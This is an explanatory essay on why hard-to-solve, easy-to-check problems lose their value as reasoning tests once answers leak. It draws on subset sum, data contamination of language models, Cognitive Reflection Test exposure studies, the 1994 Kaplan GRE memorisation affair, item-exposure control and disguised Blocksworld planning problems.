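# Why problems that are hard to solve but easy to check stop working as reasoning tests once their answers are known

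## Finding an answer, checking an answer, and what one exposure does to a test item

A reasoning test measures how well a person or a computer program works out answers that they did not already have. Test makers favour problems whose answers (a completed puzzle grid, a plan, the final number of a competition problem) take long to find but moments to check, because a grader can then mark thousands of attempts quickly and with few disputes. But such a problem measures reasoning only in a test-taker who has not seen the answer. Subbarao Kambhampati's *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024) illustrates this with a common job-interview question: why are manhole covers round? (The usual answer is that a round cover cannot fall through its own hole.) The first interviewer to ask this may have learned something about how a candidate thinks, but an interviewer who asks it today mostly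 learns whether the candidate has read the published lists of interview questions.

Teachers have always had this problem, but Kambhampati worries that it gets worse with language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A human candidate has limited time to cram, whereas developers train a language model on a large part of the web, including question banks.

### A problem that is slow to solve and quick to check

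Suppose we want to know whether some of the numbers 14, 23, 31, 47, 52 and 68 add up to exactly 113. Computer scientists call this the subset-sum problem. Finding an answer by hand takes some trial and error, but checking a proposed answer, such as 14, 31 and 68, takes only two additions.

Six numbers have only 2⁶ = 64 subsets, so a person could try them all. Each additional number doubles the count. With 40 numbers there are 2⁴⁰ subsets, about 1.1 trillion, and a computer trying a million per second would need almost 13 days to get through them. But checking a proposed subset of 40 numbers takes at most 39 additions and one comparison with the target. The answer is also short. It uses one bit per number to record whether that number is included, so 40 numbers need 40 bits. In the six-number example, the subset 14, 31 and 68 is written as 101001.

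A subset with the right sum is a *certificate*, an answer that lets anyone confirm quickly that the problem is solved. A *verifier* is the procedure that accepts or rejects a proposed answer, here by adding up its numbers. *NP* is the class of yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers have certificates that a verifier can check in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Subset sum is NP-complete, which makes it one of the hardest problems in NP. A polynomial-time method for solving it would yield one for every other problem in the class. Nobody has found such a method or proved that none exists.

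The definition requires a certificate only for "yes" answers. If no subset of the 40 numbers reaches the target, nobody knows a general way to prove it in a few lines, so a grader who receives the answer "none" has to search for a subset or trust the answer. A test maker can avoid this problem by using only items that have a solution and asking for the subset itself. This also prevents test takers from earning half the marks on average by guessing, as they could on yes-or-no questions.

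Trying every subset is a poor way to search, however. Ellis Horowitz and Sartaj Sahni published a much better one in 1974, which goes by the name of *meet in the middle*:

1. Split the 40 numbers into two lists of 20.
2. Work out every subset sum within each list. Each has 2²⁰ of them, about a million.
3. Sort both sets of sums. Start with the smallest sum from the first list and the largest from the second, and add them.
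4. If the total is too small, move up one place in the first list. If it is too large, move down one place in the second. Stop on reaching the target or the end of a list.

In the small example, the halves are 14, 23, 31 and 47, 52, 68, with eight sums each. Adding 45 from the first half (14 + 31) to 68 from the second gives the target. This method needs at most 16 sums, where brute force might need 64. For 40 numbers, it replaces 1.1 trillion subsets with about two million sums, which a laptop can compute in about a second. So the item that looked like two weeks' work is trivial for someone who knows the trick and is allowed to run a short program, though it is still hard to do with a pencil.

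"Hard" here means hard for the best known method, and that method can change. For n numbers, meet in the middle takes about 2^(n/2) steps, and for half a century nobody improved on that exponent for worst-case lists. Li and Ye (2026) did so in October 2026 in *Subset Sum via Partial Match*, with help from OpenAI's GPT-6 models, and OpenAI independently released an algorithm that runs in time 2^(0.49n). Li and Ye lowered the one half in the exponent by 1/450,000. Leaving constant factors aside, their bound halves the work for a list of 450,000 numbers but makes almost no difference for a list of 40. Typical lists may also be easier than the worst ones. *An Invitation to "Fine-grained Complexity of NP-Complete Problems"* (2026) describes a method from 2010 that has a smaller exponent than meet in the middle on random lists. A test maker who draws numbers at random gets random lists, so the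 worst-case bound overstates how hard the items are, even in theory.

### Hard families and finite lists

These bounds describe how the work grows as the problem gets bigger. They apply to infinite families of problems, such as subset sum with 40 numbers, 400, 4,000 and so on. A single list of 40 numbers has no growth rate and, in the formal sense, no complexity.

The events of October 2026 show how much finding an answer can differ from checking one. Theorists had long measured hardness by 3-SAT, the problem of assigning true or false to variables so that a list of conditions, each mentioning three variables, is satisfied. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi put forward in 1999, held that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2^(cn) on n variables, for some fixed c above zero. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports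 that OpenAI published a proof that the hypothesis is false, and Anthropic followed with its own. OpenAI's algorithm takes time 2^(O(n log log n / √log n)), up to a polynomial factor. For any fixed c above zero, that exponent is below cn once n is large enough.

Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from the paper's own parameters that the algorithm stops being an exhaustive search only at 2^131071 variables and clauses, a number of nearly 40,000 digits. On any input that fits into any computer's memory, it still tries everything. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) looks at a broader type of algorithm and finds, in its model of running time, no gain on general 3-SAT below about 2^6000 variables. So no 3-SAT puzzle that anyone could set has become easier. The theory has also mostly survived the loss of ETH, a central assumption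 about hardness. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, argue that a weaker hypothesis is still plausible, and they show how to carry lower-bound arguments over to it. This hypothesis rules out 3-SAT algorithms running in time 2^(n^(1−ε)) for any constant ε above zero.

The difference between a problem family and its members matters to test makers because a test is a finite list, and a program that prints stored answers can solve any finite list. Suppose an examiner publishes 1,000 subset-sum items of 40 numbers each. The answers take up 40,000 bits, or 5 kilobytes. A program that stores them, along with something to recognise each item by, gets full marks almost instantly but cannot solve a new item. The same reasoning explains why theorists do not count ordinary nine-by-nine Sudoku as a hard problem. There are only finitely many grids, so a table of solutions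 would work in principle, though it would be impractically large. The table for a published test is small, and the test maker has usually compiled it already.

So no theorem about subset sum can protect a fixed list of subset-sum items. Even a proof that every algorithm for subset sum needs exponential time would not apply to the 5-kilobyte program, because that program does not solve subset sum.

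### Answers that check themselves and answers that need a key

NP covers only some of the problems that test makers use. AI researchers often use a looser idea, the *asymmetry of verification*, which means that some tasks are much easier to verify than to solve. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, by the AI researcher Jason Wei, lists Sudoku, crosswords and the Instagram website as examples. The website took engineers years to write, but any layperson can see that it works. Other tasks have little asymmetry, and checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them. For some tasks, verifying a solution is harder than proposing one. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a few seconds, but it would take years to find out whether it is good for people.

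Wei also observes that an examiner can make checking easier than solving by doing work in advance. A grader with the answer key can trivially check a final answer to a competition mathematics problem, but without the key may have to solve the problem. Similarly, reading someone else's code for errors is tedious, but a grader with prepared test cases can run them and accept or reject the code at once, though the verdict is only as good as the cases' coverage.

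Easily checked answers are therefore of two kinds, which look alike to a candidate. Anybody can check a *self-checking answer* against the problem alone. The subset 14, 31, 68 is self-checking, and so is a completed Sudoku grid. A *key-checked answer*, such as the final number of a competition problem, is quick to check only because the examiner already has the right answer.

The grading method can turn one into the other. The six numbers above have a second solution, since 14, 47 and 52 also add up to 113. A grader who adds up the proposed subset accepts both solutions, but one who compares it with a key that lists only 14, 31 and 68 rejects a correct answer. Some questions are partly one and partly the other. Wei mentions finding the smallest hexagon that holds eleven unit hexagons. Anyone can check that a proposed arrangement fits and see which of two arrangements is smaller, but a drawing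 can't show that no smaller hexagon would work.

Test makers have good reasons to want quick checks of either kind. Wei's list of properties that make a task verifiable includes objective truth, speed, the ability to check many answers at once, and low noise, and he notes that virtually all popular AI benchmarks of the past ten years have had these four. (His main interest is in training, where a verifier's checks can also supply rewards.) A benchmark without these properties would have struggled to become popular, so the tests most people use tend to have answers that are easy to confirm.

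### Meeting the answer and meeting the method

*Contamination* is the presence of test items, their answers or close variants in a system's training data or in material it can look up during the test. The work left for the test taker varies a good deal from case to case.

*Answer exposure* means that the test taker has seen the answer to this item, which for the 40 numbers is the 40 bits. *Method exposure* means that the test taker has learned the technique that solves this kind of item, but has not seen this item's answer. An example is someone who has read about Horowitz and Sahni's algorithm and now faces 40 numbers that nobody has put in a list before. This person still has to produce two million sums and search them correctly, or write a program that does it, while someone who has seen the answer only has to copy it.

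Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, make a similar distinction using terms from earlier work. *Task contamination* occurs when a benchmark's training examples appear in a model's training data, and *dataset contamination* when the evaluation items or near-duplicates of them do. They regard dataset contamination as more severe, since it reduces the test to memorization, but they consider task contamination damaging too. They argue that a model that has seen three school mathematics problems of a certain style may have to reason through the fourth, while a model that has seen 10,000 can do the next one by something like muscle memory. Kambhampati holds the stronger view that further training on planning problems and their solutions merely turns planning into retrieval from memory, and that success afterwards does not prove an ability to plan.

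The case against method exposure is weaker than the case against answer exposure, though. Nearly every school examination tests methods that pupils have been taught. Teachers show pupils how to solve quadratic equations, for example, and then set new ones. A pupil who solves the new ones has learned something that works on equations the teacher never showed. Applying a known method to a new problem can also count as reasoning under Nwadike and colleagues' own definition, a search in which both the next step and the moment to stop depend on what has come up so far. Someone who carries out step 4 of meet in the middle on new numbers is doing such a search, moving up one list or down the other according to the last total. Their search is just as long even though Horowitz and Sahni thought of the method first.

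Method exposure does change what one can conclude from a correct answer. If someone knows the algorithm, a correct answer is evidence that they executed it accurately, but little evidence that they could have invented it. The item can still test whether someone can solve subset-sum problems, but it no longer measures invention. Some cases fall between method exposure and answer exposure. Someone who has seen the six-number example with every number and the target doubled has not, strictly, seen this item or its answer, but can write down 101001 without doing any arithmetic. For the purposes of a test, that is much closer to answer exposure.

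### Why easy checking makes a leak worse

The properties that make a quickly checked item convenient to grade, most obviously its short answer, also make the answer easy to spread. A 40-bit answer is ten hexadecimal characters, and the answer to a competition problem may be three digits. Such answers fit in a text message, a forum comment or the margin of someone's notes, and a model can pick them up from any of these during training. A leaked sample essay is longer, and a candidate who reproduces it word for word is easy to catch, whereas a copied 40-bit answer is identical to one the candidate worked out.

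Rumours about an examination are often wrong, which gives the examiner some protection. A self-checking answer removes that protection, because anyone who receives a proposed subset can do the 39 additions, discard it if it is false and pass it on with confidence if it is true. Key-checked answers are a little safer, since outsiders have nothing to compare them with. But several strong candidates who arrive separately at the same number have in effect confirmed it, and a website that marks submissions as right or wrong will confirm it for anyone who submits it.

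An examiner can keep the answer key secret and still lose control of the answer, because every candidate who solves the item also has it. If one candidate in a hundred solves a difficult item, then after 10,000 candidates there are a hundred correct answers in circulation, and any of them is as useful to a later candidate as the examiner's own. An item therefore leaks faster when more people try it and when those people are better at it, and popular tests attract many able people.

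Finally, the grader usually sees the answer but not how the system reached it. Kambhampati remarks that it is difficult to decide whether a system, or a human, is remembering a solution or working it out from scratch, and that the difficulty grows with the size of the question banks. (His own group disguised planning problems by renaming their parts.) The 39 additions give the same total in either case, so a verifier accepts a correct subset whether the system remembered it or worked it out.

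Nwadike and colleagues propose grading a model's written intermediate steps as well as its answer. Evaluators would check whether the steps are valid and whether they are faithful, meaning that they reflect how the model actually got to the answer. This would catch a bare recalled answer and help explain failures, but it would give up much of the speed and objectivity that made the items attractive. Worked solutions also leak together with answers, and anyone who knows that the answer is 14, 31, 68 can write a plausible account of trying 23 first and giving up on it. Checking validity does not guard against this, because every step of the account may be correct arithmetic. Evaluators would have to rely on checking faithfulness, which is much harder than checking a sum.

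### What exposure does to a score

A simple model shows how much damage this can do. Let *e* be the share of the test's items whose answers the test taker recalls, and let *p* be the test taker's ability, measured as the share of unseen items that they would solve. The recalled items all come out right and contribute e to the score. The remaining share, 1 − e, comes out right at the rate p. The expected score *s* is therefore

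s = e + (1 − e)p.

Take a test of 90 items. A test taker with ability 0.60 and no exposure gets 54 of them right and scores 0.60. Another has an ability of only 0.40 but recalls the answers to a third of the items. That gives 30 marks from memory and 24 from the other 60 items, again 54 in total and again a score of 0.60. Other combinations lead to the same place:

| Share of items recalled (e) | Ability on unseen items (p) | Score on the published test (s) |
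|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 1/3 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 1/2 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |

The test taker in the last row cannot solve anything. The grader has one equation with two unknowns, p and e, and more items from the same exposed list would only make the estimate of s more precise. Only unseen items can distinguish the rows, because e is zero for them and the score is p. With 100 unseen items, the standard error of a score around 0.40 is about 0.05, so a drop from 0.60 to 0.40 is unlikely to be chance. With 25 items, the standard error is about 0.10, and the same drop is only suggestive. Once p is known, the exposure is e = (s − p)/(1 − p), which is one third when s is 0.60 and p is 0.40.

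Subtracting p from both sides of the score equation gives the gain from exposure, e(1 − p), which is largest for the weakest test takers. If a third of the items are exposed, a test taker with ability 0.10 gains 0.30 and one with ability 0.90 gains about 0.03. Equal exposure therefore raises scores and narrows the gaps between them without changing their order, though unequal exposure can reverse it. With a third of the items exposed for both test takers, abilities of 0.50 and 0.80 become scores of 0.67 and 0.87, so the gap shrinks from 0.30 to 0.20.

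Score gains over time are ambiguous in the same way. Suppose that the second test taker in the example is a language model, and that its next version scores 0.70. Its ability may have risen from 0.40 to 0.55 while its exposure stayed at a third, or its ability may have stayed the same while its exposure rose from a third to a half. Both give 0.70, so assuming that every gain is memorization will be about as wrong as assuming that none is.

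The model treats recall as perfect, but Kambhampati stresses that language models rebuild text word by word and cannot guarantee to reproduce a complete answer. If recall succeeds with probability r and the test taker otherwise relies on ordinary ability, the same formula holds with er in place of e. A confident false memory could make the score lower than the formula gives. The model also treats exposed items as neither easier nor harder than the rest. If they differ, the score can change a lot. The test taker with ability 0.40 would have solved 36 of the 90 items unaided. The score stays at 0.40 if the 30 leaked answers all belong to those 36 items, but rises to 66 out of 90, or 0.73, if they all belong to the other 54.

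A comparison with new items also assumes that they are as hard as the old ones. If they are harder, the test maker will mistake the drop in scores for contamination. Method exposure raises p rather than e, including on unseen items of the same kind. A fresh set of subset-sum problems will therefore reveal that someone has memorized the old answers, but not that they have learned to split the list of numbers in two.

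### Questions of fact leak too

A natural objection is that none of this is special to reasoning. Answers to history and geography questions are also short and easy to pass on, and they have been on the web since it began. Yet nobody thinks a question about the capital of Australia stops working because every atlas gives the answer.

Recall is part of what a test of facts measures. Nwadike and colleagues give an example from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of knowledge, in which the candidate has to pick the name for the fallacy of treating a lack of evidence as proof. The answer, one of four options, is "appeal to ignorance". Someone who has never met the term can hardly derive it from the question, so answering requires some earlier exposure. A candidate who remembers the name has the knowledge the question is meant to test. In a reasoning test, recall takes the place of the reasoning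 the examiner wanted to see. Someone who remembers the answer 101001 has not shown any ability to solve the subset sum problem, and might not know what the digits stand for.

The objection is right that leaks make the sample of questions unrepresentative in both kinds of test. An examiner who asks 50 questions about fallacies usually wants to find out whether the candidate also knows the hundreds that are not on the test, and a candidate who learned only the 50 leaked answers will seem to know more than they do. But that candidate does at least know those 50 fallacies.

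## Human reasoning tests: the bat-and-ball question and leaked exam questions

Long before anyone tested language models, psychologists and examiners had to deal with test takers who had already seen the questions. One of the best-studied cases is the Cognitive Reflection Test, three short questions that the psychologist Shane Frederick published in 2005. In the most famous one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and the test taker has to find the price of the ball.

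Most people first think of 10 cents. A single addition shows that this is wrong, because if the ball costs 10 cents, the bat costs $1.10 and the pair costs $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents. The other two questions also have intuitive but wrong answers. If 5 machines take 5 minutes to make 5 widgets, then 100 machines take 5 minutes to make 100 widgets, though 100 minutes comes to mind first. If a patch of lily pads doubles in size every day and covers a lake on day 48, it covered half the lake on day 47, though the tempting answer is day 24.

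Test-takers can check all three answers themselves, and the arithmetic is easy. Frederick wanted to measure whether people stop to question an answer that feels right, and many don't. Across 35 early studies with 3,428 participants, the average score was 1.24 out of 3, and only 17% got all three right.

### Do people who have seen the questions score higher?

The test soon became popular, appearing in Daniel Kahneman's bestseller *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, in newspapers and in introductory psychology courses. Researchers also often give it to the same pools of online volunteers. Haigh (2016), in *Has the Standard Cognitive Reflection Test Become a Victim of Its Own Success?*, gave it to 142 people recruited online and then asked whether they had seen any of the questions before. Just over half had, and they averaged 2.36 correct answers, against 1.48 for everyone else, a difference of 0.81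 standard deviations. On the bat-and-ball question, 73.8% of those who had seen it answered correctly, compared with 40.7% of those who hadn't. Stieger and Reips (2016), in *A limitation of the Cognitive Reflection Test*, found a smaller gap of 0.41 standard deviations in a community sample of 2,272 people, 44% of whom had seen such questions before.

If Haigh's two groups were equally good at such problems to begin with, the score formula from the previous section implies that about 56% of the people who had seen the bat-and-ball question remembered its answer (0.56 + 0.44 × 0.407 ≈ 0.74). But the groups may well have differed. In Stieger and Reips' sample, for example, the experienced participants were younger and better educated than the rest.

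Meyer, Zhou and Frederick (2018), in *The non-effects of repeated exposure to the Cognitive Reflection Test*, avoided this problem by following the same people over time. They used records of 14,053 workers on Mechanical Turk, an Amazon website where people do small tasks for pay, who took the test between 1 and 25 times from 2013 to 2015. Among returning workers, who had all seen the three questions before, those who said they had seen none of them averaged 1.10 correct answers, while those who said they had seen all three averaged 1.97. So people who are good at these questions are more likely to remember having seen them, and in a survey, people who report past exposure will score higher even if exposure has no effect.

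Frequent participants also did better from the start. In the autumn of 2014, the 329 workers who took the test at least seven times averaged 1.76 correct answers on their first sitting in that series, compared with 1.41 for those who took it once. Some of this lead may come from earlier sittings that the researchers had no record of. By their seventh sitting, the frequent participants still averaged only 1.91. Overall, each further sitting added 0.024 correct answers, while the workers' own reports of past exposure would have implied a gain of 0.829.

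### Seeing a question again and being told the answer

This small gain makes sense because someone who answers 10 cents usually gets no sign that this is wrong. They could have caught the mistake with a simple sum the first time but didn't, and they tend to repeat the answer when they see the question again. Meyer and colleagues set the question in dollars, with a total of $110 and a difference of $100, so the tempting answer was $10 and the right answer was $5. Of the workers who said $10, 89% said it again the next time and only 6% switched to $5. The group of 329 also typically spent less time on later tests, going from 27 seconds on the first to 11 on the seventh. The few gains came mainly from people who kept spending time on the questions.

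Being told something about the answers made a much larger difference. In the spring of 2014, after workers had finished the test, the researchers told them that the answers were not 10, 100 and 24 and let them try again. Workers who later returned for the autumn series averaged 1.67 before this feedback, 1.93 on the second try and 2.07 when they took the test again months later. The total gain of 0.40 was about 17 times the average gain per sitting in the autumn. Everyone in the spring series got the feedback, so there was no control group, but most of the gain came immediately after the feedback.

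This explains much of the apparent conflict between the studies. Some of Haigh's participants had met the questions outside earlier research. Of those with prior exposure, 31% named books, websites or social media, and 22% named school or university, where someone is likely to have explained the solution. The 34 people who thought they had seen a correct answer averaged 2.59, against 2.13 for those who had seen the questions but no correct answer. So Haigh's gap probably reflects both exposure to the answers and the tendency of good solvers to remember the test, though we can't tell from his data how much each contributes.

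Seeing a question therefore does little by itself to spoil it as a test, but learning the answer does, and so does learning that the obvious answer is wrong. In the feedback series, nobody revealed that the ball cost $5, but a person who knows that $10 is wrong can work out the answer with a little algebra. The question then no longer tests whether they would have become suspicious on their own.

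### Higher scores that still predict behaviour

Psychologists mostly use the test to predict other things, such as patience, religious belief or the ability to tell real news from fake. It can still do this after scores rise. *Upon Repeated Reflection* (Woike, 2019) describes a reanalysis of six studies with about 2,500 participants. People with experience of the test averaged 1.65 and newcomers 1.02, but the scores predicted other measures about equally well in both groups. Meyer and colleagues also found that workers' last scores correlated with their self-reported results on the SAT, an American college admission test, almost as well as their first scores did (0.36 against 0.38).

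One explanation from Meyer and colleagues is that someone who gets every question wrong the first time and every question right later may have doubted their answers, looked up the questions, watched a video on how to solve them and remembered what they learned. A reflective person does these things, so the later score may describe them better than the first.

This argument works for people who went looking for the answer, but it is much weaker for a student whose lecturer revealed it or a worker who saw the three numbers on a website. Woike cites a post on a site for Mechanical Turk workers that lists the correct answers as common knowledge. The feedback series also gives some reason to doubt the argument. Before the feedback, scores correlated at 0.24 with success on the "Linda problem", which asks whether a woman who sounds like a feminist is more likely to be a bank teller or a feminist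 bank teller. By the last autumn sitting, that correlation had fallen to 0.19, while the correlation with a test of visual patterns had not fallen.

Woike tested for memorised answers by giving 1,966 workers one of four versions of the bat-and-ball question. In one version the bat costs $1.00, rather than $1.00 more than the ball, so the ball costs 10 cents, and anyone who answers 5 has probably remembered the solution to the original question. Woike found evidence of this memorisation and confusion on Mechanical Turk. In a second study, a test with changed numbers correlated better with other measures than the original test did. In one of its questions, a golden bat and a golden ball cost $5,000 together and the bat costs $4,000 more than the ball, so the ball costs $500 and a remembered "5" is wrong.

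Still, becoming well known has harmed the test less than Haigh feared. Meyer, Attali and colleagues found in *Cognitive reflection is a distinct and measurable trait* (2024) that the test predicts a wide range of beliefs, preferences and judgments better than more typical mathematics tests do.

### How Kaplan rebuilt a live exam

Unlike most volunteers in psychology studies, entrance exam candidates gain something by scoring higher. Meyer and colleagues (2018) cite a meta-analysis of tests used in education and at work, in which each repeat raised scores by 0.21 standard deviations, about ten times the effect they found for the Cognitive Reflection Test. They attribute the larger effect partly to stronger incentives and to feedback after every attempt. Some of the increase may also reflect bad luck on the earlier attempt, since people who did worse than expected are the most likely to try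 again.

Candidates can also help one another, as happened in 1994 with the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), an admission test for graduate schools run by the Educational Testing Service (ETS). In November 1993, ETS introduced a computerised adaptive version, which gives harder questions after correct answers and easier ones after mistakes. ETS offered the paper version four times a year with different questions each time, but candidates could take the adaptive version on almost any day. According to the judge's opinion in the lawsuit that followed (Motz, 1997, *Educ. Testing Serv. v. Stanley H. Kaplan, Educ. Ctr., Ltd*), ETS used a single pool of questions until the end of September 1994 and then a second one. In May of that year, ETS had assured a New York State Senate committee that it used many pools at once.

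Kaplan, a large test-preparation company, sent 22 employees to take the adaptive test in the second half of 1994. The lists of remembered questions from three of them, who took it between late October and mid-November, overlapped heavily. Kaplan then sent fifteen more in different parts of the country and compiled about 200 questions then in use. The *Los Angeles Times*, in *Electronic Grad School Test Challenged* (1994), reported Kaplan's estimate that this was 70% to 80% of the questions on the test. The employees memorised only the questions, not ETS's answer key, but a coaching company can work out the answers itself and its customers can then learn them.

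Kaplan gave ETS the list on December 10. Nancy Cole, the president of ETS, allegedly replied that the questions were old. Two more Kaplan employees then took the test and found the same questions still in use. ETS suspended the adaptive test for the last week of December and offered it in only two or three weeks of most months until August 1995. It began to rotate its question pools, sped up the writing of new ones, and studied how easily people could memorise questions and how much they would gain from knowing them in advance.

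ETS also sued Kaplan for copying its questions. *ETS Settles Lawsuit Against Kaplan Over Alleged Misuse of Test Questions* (Viadero, 1998) reports that Kaplan settled for $150,000 and agreed not to memorise and reproduce ETS questions again. Kaplan was not a neutral investigator. It used the affair to advertise its research, and Motz noted that it had misled the press about how organised the effort was. At the time, Cole said there was no evidence that the leak had affected anyone's results. But *ETS and Test Cheating*, by FairTest, a campaign group critical of ETS, reports that she later testified that one or two good memorisers could have given a later candidate a substantial advantage.

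Real candidates eventually shared questions. Mayfield (2002), in *A D-Minus for Computer Exams*, reports that ETS investigated after GRE verbal scores from China rose suddenly, and found Asian-language websites offering questions from the live test. The GRE went back to paper in some regions.

### Limiting how many candidates see each question

Adaptive tests tend to overuse their best questions. At the start, the computer has no information about the candidates, so it uses the same ability estimate for all of them. If it always picks the most informative question for that estimate, everyone gets the same first question and then one of two second questions, depending on whether their first answer was right.

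Sympson and Hetter proposed a remedy in 1985 for the computerised aptitude test of the US armed forces. Their method separates selecting a question from administering it. After the computer has selected the best question for a candidate, it draws a random number to decide whether to ask it. If not, it sets the question aside for that candidate and repeats the procedure with the next best. van der Linden and Veldkamp (2002), in *Constraining Item Exposure in Computerized Adaptive Testing with Shadow Tests*, write the relation as

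P(administered) = P(administered | selected) × P(selected).

The test maker sets a ceiling r for the left-hand side, which is the share of candidates who are asked the question. If the computer selects a question for more than that share of candidates, the chance K that it then asks the question must be r / P(selected). For all other questions, K is 1.

Suppose a test has 1,000 candidates and a ceiling of one quarter. To pick the first question, the computer ranks four questions, A to D, from most to least informative, and the ranking is the same for everyone.

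| Question | Candidates for whom it is selected | K | Candidates who see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 1/4 | 250 |
| B | 750 | 1/3 | 250 |
| C | 500 | 1/2 | 250 |
| D | 250 | 1 | 250 |

Test makers can't work out these values in advance for a real test, because holding back one question sends more candidates to the next. With no limits, all 1,000 candidates would see A. Setting K for A to 1/4 sends 750 of them to B, which is still too many, so B needs its own limit, and then so does C. Test makers therefore simulate the whole test repeatedly and adjust K after each round. *CAT-ASVAB Item Pool Development and Evaluation*, a technical bulletin on the military test, gives the results for its arithmetic section, where the ceiling was one third. The share of simulated candidates who saw the most-used question fell from 100% to 56%, then to 40%, and settled at around 36%, slightly above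 the target. The scores became slightly less precise because the computer no longer always asked the best question.

A limit on how often a question is used overall can still allow heavy use within one group. Kelly (1999), in *A Review of Item Exposure Control Procedures for Enhancing Test Security*, describes a simulation in which 20% of all candidates saw a very difficult question, including nearly all of the strongest candidates. A later version of the method sets a separate limit for each ability level, and Kelly says that ETS adopted it for the GRE.

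No version gives much protection against an organised group. Suppose each candidate has a one in four chance of seeing a certain question, and 20 people take the test to collect questions. The chance that none of them sees it is 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. Even if each person remembers only a tenth of what they see, the group will bring back about 40% of the questions shown that often. According to FairTest, an ETS test designer had warned before the launch that no amount of exposure control could rule this out.

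A lower ceiling helps but requires many more questions. If a test asks each candidate 30 questions, a ceiling of one quarter requires a pool of at least 120, and a ceiling of 1% requires at least 3,000. "We don't have an infinite supply of questions," Cole told the *Los Angeles Times*. The newspaper reported that about 420,000 people took the GRE each year, a quarter of them (about 105,000) on computer. Even with a ceiling of 1%, up to 1,050 of the computer candidates could see the same question if it stayed in use all year, so ETS would still have had to keep replacing its questions.

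## Planning problems with the names changed

ETS had to keep writing new questions, which is slow and expensive. Researchers who test planning can more cheaply keep the same problem and change its words, which they call *obfuscation*. A test taker who remembers a solution in the old words may not recognise the problem in the new ones, but one who works the solution out should do about as well as before. Reliance on memorised answers is only one of several reasons scores can fall after renaming.

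### Checking a plan step by step

A planning problem consists of an initial state, a goal and a list of possible actions. Each action has *preconditions*, which must be true before anyone can take it, and *effects*, the facts it makes true or false. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to one that meets the goal.

The standard textbook example is Blocksworld, in which a hand rearranges blocks on a table, one at a time. A block is *clear* if nothing is on top of it and the hand isn't holding it. An empty hand can pick up a clear block from the table or unstack a clear block from another block. A hand that holds a block can put it down on the table or stack it on a clear block. The preconditions for stacking A on B, for example, are that the hand is holding A and that B is clear. Afterwards A is on B, A is clear, the hand is empty and B is no longer clear.

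Suppose that block C is on block A, and that A and B are on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. It's tempting to start by stacking B on C, since that achieves half the goal at once, but A is then at the bottom of the tower and the hand has to take everything apart to reach it. A plan that works takes six steps:

| Step | Preconditions to check | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
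| 1. Unstack C from A | C is on A and clear, hand is empty | Hand holds C; A and B on the table |
| 2. Put down C | Hand holds C | A, B and C on the table |
| 3. Pick up B | B is on the table and clear, hand is empty | Hand holds B; A and C on the table |
| 4. Stack B on C | Hand holds B, C is clear | B on C; A and C on the table |
| 5. Pick up A | A is on the table and clear, hand is empty | Hand holds A; B on C |
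| 6. Stack A on B | Hand holds A, B is clear | A on B, B on C |

A plan validator is a program that works through a plan in this way, keeping track of the state. It rejects the plan at the first action whose preconditions are false. For example, it would reject a plan that began by picking up A, because C is on top of A. If every action is possible, the validator checks whether the goal holds at the end. It needs no answer key and accepts any plan that works, even an inefficient one.

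### How hard it is to find a plan

Finding some valid plan in Blocksworld is easy. One can unstack every block onto the table, then build the goal towers from the bottom up, which is how the six-step plan above works. With n blocks, this takes at most 4(n − 1) actions. Each block needs at most two actions to come down and two to go back up, but at least one block starts on the table and at least one can stay there.

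Finding a shortest plan is much harder. Naresh Gupta and Dana Nau proved in 1992 that it is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP. Checking that a plan is a shortest one is also harder, because running it through a validator doesn't show whether a shorter plan exists.

Planning in general is harder still. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) points out that it is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Most computer scientists believe these are harder than anything in NP. One difficulty is that a plan can be too long to serve as a certificate. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, moving 40 discs from one peg to another takes at least 2⁴⁰ − 1 moves, so checking the plan would take about as long as trying every subset of 40 numbers.

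So the gap between finding a plan and checking one depends on the domain (the set of rules, such as those of Blocksworld) and on whether the test asks for any plan or a shortest one. Most tests of language models accept any plan. A Blocksworld test of this kind therefore isn't hard in the complexity-theory sense. It mainly tests whether the solver can apply a few rules many times without making a mistake, which was difficult for early language models.

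### Mystery Blocksworld

The best-known test of this kind is *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022), from Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University. The researchers used a program to generate 600 Blocksworld problems, along with problems about delivering packages by truck and plane. The Blocksworld problems have three to five blocks and need between 2 and 16 steps. Each prompt explains the rules in full, so in principle a model needs no prior knowledge of the domain. But models have also seen words like "pick up" and "on top of" in other text about moving objects, and the researchers wanted to know how much they relied on that familiarity.

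They therefore made a disguised version, Mystery Blocksworld, in which picking up a block becomes "attack", unstacking "feast", putting down "succumb" and stacking "overcome". "A is on top of B" becomes "A craves B". The example above now begins with C craving A, and the goal is for A to crave B and B to crave C. The plan is to feast C from A, succumb C, attack B, overcome B from C, attack A and overcome A from B. The prompt still gives every precondition and effect, in the new words. A second disguise replaces the names with random strings of letters and digits.

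A classical planner, a program that searches for plans using only the formal description, treats all these names as arbitrary labels. Fast Downward, a widely used planner, solved all 600 problems in every version, in about a quarter of a second each. Drew McDermott introduced the idea of disguising domains at the International Planning Competition in 1998, long before language models, to make sure that the competing planners did not depend on particular domains. Some planners that use machine learning are also unaffected by renaming. *GADAR* (2026) uses an automatic test, run after every change to the way its system represents problems, to confirm that a renamed problem produces exactly the same input as the original.

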